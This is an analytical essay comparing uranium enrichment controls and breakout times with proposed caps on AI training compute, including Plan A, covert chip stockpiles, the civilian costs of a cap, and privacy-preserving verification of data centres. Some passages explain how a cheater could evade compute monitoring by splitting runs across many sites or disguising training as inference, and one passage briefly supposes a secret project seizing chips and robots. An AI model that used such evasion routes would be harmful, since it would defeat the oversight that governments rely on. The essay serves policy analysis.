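A breakout time makes sense only if something important changes when the work is finished. AI Frontiers argues that this is true of bombs but not of AI. With nuclear weapons, "you either have them or you don't", and even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms a country's position. The essay points to the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as evidence of how much governments care about that threshold. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine. Its value rises with its performance, so a country with slightly better AI than last year has gained something without crossing a threshold.

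This overstates the case for bombs a little, since a country's second and tenth bombs matter too. But the first bomb clearly matters far more than the first kilogram of enriched uranium, and AI has no obvious equivalent of that first bomb. A cap at 10²⁶ operations would allow a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ and forbid one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶, although their abilities might be almost the same.

Some abilities are closer to all or nothing. For example, a model roughly either can or can't guide an amateur through making a particular pathogen. A government could in principle estimate a breakout time to that ability, but it would need to know in advance how much training the ability takes, and developers usually learn this by training a model and testing it.

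The essay's one concession is that superintelligence might have an all-or-nothing effect if whoever built it first gained a lasting advantage. It calls superintelligence an "ambiguous and unproven" concept and adds that weaker AI would be valuable anyway. The concession matters because the proposals with the strictest controls are aimed at superintelligence. MIRI wants to prevent it, and Plan A is meant to delay it until 2040. Someone who expects superintelligence soon can accept nearly everything the essay says about today's AI and still think that AI has a decisive threshold.

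Even if superintelligence is a threshold that a country either has or hasn't crossed, breakout time can't be calculated because nobody knows how many operations it takes to reach it. An estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

### One percent of the machines

Counting errors also have different consequences for the two technologies. Suppose inspectors in Iran had missed one percent of the 19,000 centrifuges installed before the deal. At 0.9 SWU a year each, those 190 machines would have done 171 SWU a year. They would have taken about 31 years to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium, or about 26 years if Iran had also diverted the whole 300 kg stockpile that the deal allowed.

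The same 190 machines would be far more dangerous today, because Iran has uranium at 60 percent. By Goldston's figure, finishing the enrichment of that whole stock, enough for about ten bombs, would take 564 SWU, or roughly 56 SWU per bomb. The 190 machines could do the work for one bomb in about four months. Under the deal, a small undercount of machines was tolerable because the stockpile limit kept Iran's head start small.

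If inspectors missed one percent of the world's AI chips, that would be 150,000 H100-equivalents, based on the January 2026 estimate of 15 million reported by The Decoder. At 30 percent utilisation, they would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 26 days. If the world stock is nearer the higher estimate of 22 million, the run would take 18 days.

The results differ so much because the world's chips could train far more models in a year than Iran's centrifuges could supply bombs. Iran's 19,000 centrifuges could make about three bombs' worth of material a year from natural uranium, so one percent of them would take about 30 years to make enough for one bomb. The world's chips could perform about 1,400 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year, and one percent of them could perform 14. The missing chips would take 30 years only if the dangerous model needed about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

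The example favors the cheater by assuming that the missing chips are all in one place. A site with 150,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 200 megawatts, which satellites and electricity records could probably reveal. If the cheater spread the chips across more than 9,000 sites of 16 chips each, Epoch AI's rough extrapolation suggests that the run would need about six times as much compute. It would then take five months, if the cheater could get training to work across so many sites.

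Still, the number of missing chips in the example is realistic, since it is well below Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips have been smuggled to China. Those chips went to many buyers, who mostly use them for ordinary business. If a government gathered all 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's central estimate into one cluster, it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six days.

### Plan A's reply

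Plan A's designers accept that some chips will stay hidden, but they don't think a cheater's first large training run is the event to worry about. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Kokotajlo's view that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. In the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and devotes roughly half of them to AI research and development, which gives the open projects about 200 times as much computing power as the hidden one. Because the pace of AI progress depends heavily on compute, the AI Futures Project gives a cheater little chance of a decisive advantage within a decade.

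The argument replaces a fixed target with a relative one. A first Iranian bomb would be dangerous however many warheads other countries had, because those countries have no reliable way to stop it from reaching a city. But a hidden model's military value depends partly on what its opponents have. If a cheater trains a model that is good at breaking into computers, but every other government has a better one that finds and fixes the weaknesses first, the cheater gains little. So the question in Plan A is how long the hidden project would need to get ahead of everyone else, which depends on how fast everyone else is moving.

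A hidden stock of chips also falls behind unless the cheater keeps buying more in secret. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a hidden stock that started equal to OpenAI's and never grew would have one sixty-fourth of OpenAI's computing power after three years.

A full halt would take away this protection, because it would fix the target, as the significant quantity does for a bomb. Suppose the best open model took 10²⁸ operations and a hidden group with 150,000 H100s can perform 1.4 × 10²⁷ a year. The group would at first need about seven years to match the model. But if governments froze the open frontier and the group's better methods cut the operations needed threefold each year, two years later it would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations, or about ten months of work.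 If the open projects had instead continued, with the same improved methods and a hundred times as many chips, they would have moved far out of reach.

One of Plan A's authors conceded this in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. When a reader asked why governments shouldn't just destroy the chip factories, the author replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A but might under a long halt, if the covert project made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient while negotiations dragged on. He thought it wasn't obvious which way this would go. The reader answered that hidden chips would probably wear out within about five years, and that spies would more likely than not find the project. The reader also thought Plan A was more vulnerable in one respect, because a secret project that got ahead could take over some of the huge stock of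 chips and robots that Plan A allows the world to build.

### How much time is left to respond

The relative target also changes the purpose of a breakout time. Heinonen divides breakout time into detection time and action time. If Iran had broken the deal openly, he expected the IAEA to notice within about two weeks and its board to need another week or two to act. If Iran had broken it secretly, laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples would have taken at least two months, and confirming the result another month. A year's breakout time would still have left nine months to respond. Iran's capacity was fixed, so this margin would have been nearly the same in the fifth year of the deal as in the first, unless Iran introduced better centrifuges.

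*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) does a similar calculation for a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower. It assumes that the follower cheats while the leader stays paused, until either the leader has detected the cheating and restarted its own programme or the pause ends. The follower's "catch-up time" is how long it needs to reach the point where the leader paused. The leader is safe only if it would restart before the follower catches up.

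Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time the follower would need to catch up shrinks even if both sides obey. In the calibrated example, it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. If the leader allows itself a year to detect cheating and respond, a follower that starts cheating halfway through a two-year pause overtakes it more than three months before that year is up. These numbers come from a model with assumed growth rates, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures. The paper's remedies are to shorten the allowed response time as the pause goes on, restart earlier, or add other safeguards.

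The rules for leaving an agreement have to fit the same margin. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a case in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. That run would bring it roughly level with the leading members, who would want to withdraw and start training again. The paper discusses a notice period of four months, which is shorter than most in a sample of 86 international agreements. In four months, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so even this short notice period would give the newcomer time for a large training run.

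### Where a relative lead is not enough

Plan A's reply about military competition is persuasive as long as compute matters more than ideas. A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion thinks researchers will probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another participant attributes about 90 percent of algorithmic progress to scale and compute, which would favour the open projects, but he gives no source. Alexander accepts that two governments that don't trust each other can no longer make such a deal once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, which is one reason Plan A aims to finish within a couple of decades.

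The reply applies to some dangers better than others. A better open model helps a government defend its computer networks, because defenders can use it to find the same weaknesses that attackers would. It helps much less against a new pathogen, since people would still have to make and distribute a vaccine after the first infections. A hidden group that wanted to cause an epidemic would need only a model good enough for that task, even if it was far behind the leading models. Governments would need to know how much training such a model takes, and the breakout calculation would again lack a figure equivalent to the significant quantity of uranium.

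## Civilian uses of uranium and of chips

Any cap restricts some harmless work along with the dangerous kind, and voters and companies will tolerate it only if they lose little. Enrichment limits meet this condition. Iran gave up about two-thirds of its centrifuges under a 2015 agreement without losing any electricity. A cap on AI chips, however, would restrict machines that hundreds of millions of people already use through chatbots.

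### Why reactor fuel is easy to permit

Reactor fuel lies so far below weapons grade that a laboratory can tell the two apart from a tiny sample, and a power company has no reason to want anything close to bomb material. A ceiling of 5 percent would cost it nothing. (Iran's ceiling of 3.67 percent was a little low for many modern reactors.)

A reactor's demand for fuel is also limited, because its power determines how fast it consumes fuel. A reactor that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity takes in about 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year. At 4.5 percent uranium-235, with tails at 0.3 percent, each kilogram requires 6.2 SWU, so a year's fuel requires about 125,000 SWU and costs roughly $23 million to enrich. All the world's reactors together need about 50 million SWU a year, which would cost less than $10 billion at the same price.

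Limits on machines don't by themselves separate civilian from military use. A plant that could fuel one reactor could instead make enough weapons-grade uranium for 23 bombs a year. Starting from natural uranium, it would finish the first bomb's worth in about 16 days. The 5,060 centrifuges that Iran kept under the 2015 nuclear deal would have needed 27 years to make one year's fuel for such a reactor. In 2014 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the country would eventually need 190,000 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year, about 40 times the capacity of those centrifuges.

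Iran could manage with so few centrifuges because Russia supplied the fuel for its only power reactor, at Bushehr. Negotiators could therefore keep Iran's enrichment plant far too small for civilian needs without depriving any civilians.

Some lawful uses fall in the dangerous range. American and British submarines run on uranium enriched above 90 percent, some research reactors use highly enriched fuel, and several new power reactor designs need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. But these reactors are few, and governments know where they are.

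People who use electricity from a nuclear reactor need no monitoring, since nobody can turn the electricity back into uranium. Inspectors need to follow the uranium only as far as the reactor and its spent fuel, which contains plutonium. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, so a country that has to do without it can burn gas or build solar farms.

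### One chip, many jobs

AI chips have no equivalent of an enrichment level. An H100 can help train a leading model one day, answer customers' questions the next, and forecast the weather the day after, because its operator only has to change the software. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to an AI scenario, measures training and inference in the same unit, H100-equivalents, because both draw on the same stock of chips.

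AI chips also do ordinary work such as weather forecasting. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a model that produces a ten-day forecast for the whole world in under a minute on one of Google's chips. Training it took 32 chips about four weeks, or roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP at 30 percent of their rated speed. Someone monitoring the chips' power supply could have seen that they were busy, but not that they were training a weather model.

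Companies seldom publish how they divide their chips between training and inference. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $2 billion going to answering users and $5 billion to research and training, mostly experiments rather than the final runs of released models. The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, and in February 2025 DeepSeek's servers used about 44,000 chip-hours a day to answer users. At that rate, answering users would take as much computing in about nine weeks as the final training run. This comparison leaves out DeepSeek's experiments, which explains part of the difference from OpenAI. The figures for both companies are more than a year old, and companies can change the split at any time.

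Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projects that chipmakers could supply 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run. This estimate already allows for several laboratories dividing up the chips and setting some aside to serve customers.

Civilian demand for chips has no natural limit like the one a reactor's power sets on its demand for fuel. Google reported that its products processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024, 480 trillion a year later, and 1.3 quadrillion by October 2025. Some of that growth came from new users. The UK government's *Compute Evidence Annex* reports that 21 percent of British businesses were using AI in July 2025, up from 13 percent a year earlier, and that about four in ten adults used chatbots for personal purposes. Existing users can also use far more computing, for instance by having a model work on a task for hours instead of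 answering one question.

Plan A, a scenario for slowing AI down, would still allow enormous growth in computing power. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a blogger's review of the scenario, quotes a limit of fourfold annual growth in the production of computing power and a cap for the United States of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. That cap is about 15 for every American, nearly as many as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored. Plan A predicts that buyers would want still more.

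### The argument that strict control reaches everyone

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* sets out the case against treating chips like uranium. The essayist is a specialist in AI workloads who reports having played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. The essay is aimed at people who defend heavy controls on chips by pointing to the controls on uranium. Its argument has five steps:

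1. In large quantities, uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so governments can control it without monitoring the people who use the electricity.
2. AI chips are themselves a general-purpose technology, roughly as much as other computer chips.
3. Nobody knows a technique that identifies or prevents only the excessively risky uses while preserving the privacy and freedom of nearly all other users.
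4. Strict control of chips would therefore intrude on all people and industries.
5. Whoever ran the controls would hold great power and might use it to make authoritarian rule permanent, so the controls could themselves cause an irreversible catastrophe.

The essayist accepts some export controls, and rules that make sellers check who their customers are, but objects to how severe the larger proposals are.

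The account of uranium is accurate enough, because there are few exceptions. The claim that AI chips are about as general as other chips goes too far. Designers build AI chips to do huge numbers of low-precision multiplications. A simulation of air flowing over a wing usually needs 64-bit numbers, and at that precision an H100 runs at less than a tenth of its rated 16-bit speed. H100s are also not used to run phones or cash registers. Still, people use AI models for a very wide range of tasks. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing power, concede in a footnote that capable models have more varied uses than enriched uranium.

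The most important claim is that no suitable technique exists, and it covers two problems. An inspector might want to know whether a cluster is training a large model, or what its users are trying to achieve.

The essayist is right about users' aims. A chemist designing a drug and a poisoner may send a model the same question. Nobody can recognise bad intentions without reading the messages, and even reading them often isn't enough.

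Training is easier to recognise because the signs don't depend on the content of users' requests. The chips in a large training run usually exchange far more data than chips serving customers, and they stay on one job for weeks. The classifiers that Ansari reviewed usually detect training when nobody is hiding it. However, Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was "likely unacceptably intrusive" for countries to monitor each other's workloads with the techniques of the time.

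A ban on dangerous uses would intrude on everyone, as the essayist says. A limit on the size of training runs would do so only if enforcing it required inspectors to read customers' messages. Researchers have not yet solved the engineering problem of enforcing the limit without reading them. The essayist spent months looking for a solution and concluded that there was probably none.

The warning about power doesn't depend on privacy, because an agency that could switch off the world's AI chips would be powerful even if it never read a message. Sastry and colleagues, who think control over computing is fairly widely distributed today, similarly warn that central control could help powerful groups suppress dissent or capture the regulator. The essayist believes the danger from strict control is probably greater than the danger it would prevent, but gives no estimate of either. Someone who puts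 the chance of human extinction from AI at 50 percent could accept everything the essayist says about the danger of strict control and still choose it.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered a similar criticism in July 2026, after several people called Plan A a "global panopticon". His Astral Codex Ten article doesn't mention the essay, but it challenges the claim that strict control would intrude on everyone. Plan A's rules would apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centres, which would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell their chips. Data centres that train models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their runs, and be able to prove what code they had run. Eventually, the chips would carry software that let either the United States or China stop them at any time.

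He compares this to the American rules on controlled drugs such as Xanax, an anxiety medicine. Factories and pharmacies must register and are inspected, yet a month's supply costs $14, and most people never notice the system. He expects the chip industry to be easier to regulate because it has fewer factories and larger companies. If American industries were ranked by how annoying their regulations are, he guesses that Plan A would move chipmaking from about the 50th percentile to the 95th. A chip expert he consulted guessed it would move from the 20th to the 95th.

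The comparison supports his claim that governments can regulate factories without watching the whole population. It is less helpful on privacy, because American pharmacies record each patient's prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as Xanax, in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The same rule for AI would mean a government register of chatbot users. Plan A proposes no such register, and if its ban on companies keeping records of consumers' conversations worked, AI users would have more privacy than these patients.

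Alexander also argues that companies already watch their users. Months before a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had banned the shooter's account, and about a dozen of its employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities. This shows that AI users have less privacy than many of them assume. But customers who dislike one company's monitoring can now switch to another company or run an open-weight model at home. Plan A would eventually restrict the second option by ending new open-weight releases.

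Alexander's reply is weakest on the power to stop chips remotely. If a bank or a hospital depended on an AI model, a quarrel between Washington and Beijing could cut off its access within minutes. A reactor usually runs for one to two years on a load of fuel, so stopping deliveries can't cause a blackout the same day. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, describes data centres placed where the other side could destroy them as "valuable economic hostages" and argues that each government would be tempted to seize or sabotage them in a crisis. Alexander's comparison with drugs doesn't address this, because no foreign government can switch off an American pharmacy.

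The essayist and Alexander agree more than their language suggests, since both would accept checks on who buys large numbers of chips. They disagree about who should be able to stop the chips and how much inspectors would need to see inside data centres.

How intrusive a plan is also depends on how much it tries to slow AI. The blog post *Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses Plan A, but argues that a near-total halt, slowing progress tenfold, would take "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance". Regulators would have to police ordinary research, and the line between it and banned research would be unclear.

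### Phones, laptops and gaming computers

Few people own the chips that these rules would cover. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The share has probably risen since then. In late 2025, makers were shipping about 18 million H100-equivalents a year, though fewer physical chips, because many count as more than one H100. Phone makers sell about 1.2 billion handsets a year, so there would be at most one or two AI chips for every hundred new phones.

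These counts support Alexander's point that almost nobody would need a licence. They provide little information about privacy, because someone who owns no AI chips may still send private messages to a data centre full of them.

Plan A estimates that training a leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. As a rough check, suppose people own 7 billion of these devices, and each can do a trillion operations a second. Five percent of them would have a combined rated speed of 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At a sixth of that speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take 100 days. Home internet connections would probably slow the network further, so the estimate doesn't seem too high.

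The computing power of consumer devices is also growing, and Alexander reports that at present rates it would double by the mid-2030s, or sooner if advanced AI caused an economic boom. A cheater would then need only 2.5 to 5 percent of it. If production seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, Plan A would have governments limit the total through tradable permits, which would act like a tax on buyers, or require makers to redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI. People would keep the phones they already owned, and if governments did both, the limit would apply only to chips that makers hadn't redesigned.

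The redesign would be hard to make permanent. In 2021 Nvidia tried to keep gaming cards for gamers by making some of them slow at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks it accidentally released software that lifted the limit on one model, and by May 2022 mining programs had bypassed the limit entirely. A restriction on training might last longer if designers built it into the circuits, but training often uses the same calculations as games and photographs, so it would be hard to block one without slowing the others.

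Better training methods are a more urgent problem than growth in hardware. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the share of the world's devices needed to match today's leading models would fall from 5–10 percent to 0.2–0.4 percent in three years. That is still tens of millions of devices, too many to recruit in secret without malicious software.

The line between consumer and data-centre chips has already shifted once. The American export rules of October 2023 covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card for gamers, and Nvidia had to design a slower version for China. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that supporters of the Chip Security Act, a later American bill to track exported chips, say it covers data-centre processors and leaves gaming hardware alone. An RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's 8-bit speed, so the treaty's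 limit of 16 H100-equivalents would let a person keep about 48 of them. That is plenty for a household but could be too few for an animation studio.

### What a cap would cost

How much the limit burdens civilians depends mostly on where governments set it. The table converts four compute thresholds into rental costs, assuming each H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 30 percent of its rated speed.

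| Threshold | What happens there | Rental cost | Who might reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Extra scrutiny, in Belfield's plan | $190 million | The largest AI developers |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on training a new model, in the treaty | $1.9 million | A well-funded start-up |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model, in the treaty | $190,000 | A company adapting a published model |
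| 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring, in the treaty | $19,000 | A university laboratory |

GraphCast would have stayed just below the lowest threshold. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, used fewer than 10²³ operations according to Sastry and colleagues, so at worst its developers would have needed approval. Many useful scientific models are small enough to avoid a ban, but a $19,000 project that needs an international agency's approval might never start. Sastry and colleagues also report the worry that a threshold exempting most companies at first will cover more of them as computing use grows. They link this to a broader argument that software has contributed so much to growth because people can usually write and run it without permission.

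Inspections and paperwork would probably add little to the price of a chip. Alexander guesses a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year. A 3 percent increase would therefore offset about a month of that decline. But his guess excludes the effect of scarcity on price. Plan A limits how much computing power anyone can make, and in the scenario buyers compete for permits, which become "the expensive binding constraint". Rodriguez and Cox report that the proceeds would pay for a citizens' dividend, so some of the extra cost would return to the public.

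*Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, the blogger who reviewed Plan A, gives the most detailed estimate of the wider cost. It models a two-year pause starting in 2028 that cuts spending on AI training by 90 percent and slows AI progress fivefold. The blogger assumes that regulators would sometimes mistake harmless work for banned research, slowing other high-performance computing by 15 percent. The table shows the predicted losses in stock-market value.

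| Companies | Assumed value before the pause | Immediate loss | Loss after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| Leading AI developers | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| Makers of AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| The rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12% | 1% |
| All of them | $72 trillion | 28% | 18% |

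In this model, AI revenue falls only slightly, from $930 billion in 2027 to $911 billion in 2028, because the cheaper computing freed by the pause goes to running existing models. Without the pause, revenue would have reached $1.52 trillion. Most of the cost is therefore growth that customers and investors miss out on, and people could keep using the services they already had.

The figures are very uncertain. In the model, AI revenue without a pause reaches $200 trillion in 2040, more than the entire world economy produces today. The modeled pause would also destroy $840 trillion of market value in the AI sector, nearly 12 times the combined value of every company in the table. That contradicts the $20 trillion immediate loss that the table implies. The immediate fall in the S&P 500 ranges from 19 to 36 percent, depending on the assumptions about how central AI is to growth and how much it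 depends on new training. The length of the pause has much less effect. A four-year pause lowers the index by 29.6 percent, compared with 27.5 percent for a one-year pause.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes a stronger objection, that pausing AI today would be like pausing electricity in 1880. If AI comes to do most human work, it will drive nearly all economic growth, and stopping it would stop growth too. The analogy fits a halt to all AI better than a cap on training, because under a cap people could keep finding new uses for existing models, as they did with electric motors. Uranium is the easier case because limiting enrichment restricts only one way of making electricity, while limiting chips restricts AI, which the analogy equates with electricity itself.

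### Sparing civilian users

Governments could exempt inference, which would let companies serve as many customers as their chips allowed. In the short run, this might make AI services cheaper. If half the world's AI chips were doing research and training, and 90 percent of those switched to serving customers, capacity for customers would nearly double. The exemption would protect the most people for the least effort, but it has two gaps. Someone could use extra inference to get better results from an existing model, and much of the work in training a reasoning model looks like inference.

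Inspectors would also need to confirm that exempt chips were running inference. *Article VII* of a draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let an international agency slow the connections between chips to distinguish inference from training. If the agency still couldn't be sure what the chips were doing, their owners would have to switch them off. Civilian users would then lose the use of those chips because inspection methods were poor, even if nobody had cheated.

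A limit based on cluster size would exempt small owners. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer hardware and small-scale computing from controls. For rented chips, they suggest checking only customers who directly buy large amounts, using information cloud companies already have, such as chip-hours and how the chips are connected. This would hardly affect the privacy of ordinary consumers, though it would miss training runs split among many small sites. It also wouldn't exempt most users' data, because the few companies that own most AI chips serve millions of people from their largest data centres.

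Privacy-preserving checks would try to protect that data. Sastry and colleagues point to "information barriers", which inspectors developed for nuclear warheads. A machine measures the warhead but shows the inspector only whether it passes, so the warhead's design stays secret. A similar system for data centres might show a regulator only whether the chips had been used within the rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips could report how much compute a job used, or what kind of training it involved, without exposing the developer's secrets.

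*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that could work on existing chips. Devices in the data centre capture evidence of every forward pass, which is one run of data through a model, and record which hardware performed it and when. Trusted computers then repeat some of the work to check that it matches. The equipment is kept off outside networks so that the evidence can't leak. A contributor to the paper's online discussion calls the design "basically a 'panopticon'", because the operator can't predict which connection the inspectors will sample. However, the design monitors the data centre's operator and is meant to avoid monitoring its users.

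Sampling would help protect users' privacy. As with Shavit's random checks on chips, inspectors who re-ran 500 randomly chosen pieces of work would almost certainly notice if one percent of all the work were disguised training. On a service that handles a billion requests a day, any one request would have a one in two million chance of being chosen. But unless the inspectors chose immediately, the operator would have to keep every request until they drew their sample, which would conflict with Plan A's promise that companies would keep no records.

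*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, argues that a developer could use cryptography to prove facts about a large training run without revealing anything else. Shavit had thought such proofs were far too slow for large runs. If the method works in practice, it would remove much of the privacy objection to a training cap, but not the objection to giving one body so much power.

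For now, physical inspection is the best-tested method and also the most intrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access to the data centres. The technical alternatives are at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that taps the network connections of a single rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats samples of its work. Alexander expects the technology Plan A needs to take one or two years. But according to *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A's own assessment found that developers were behind schedule on core work, such as physical inspection and protection against leaks, or had not started it. A government that imposed a cap before this work was finished would have to choose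 between letting inspectors see more of users' work and switching off chips that people rely on.
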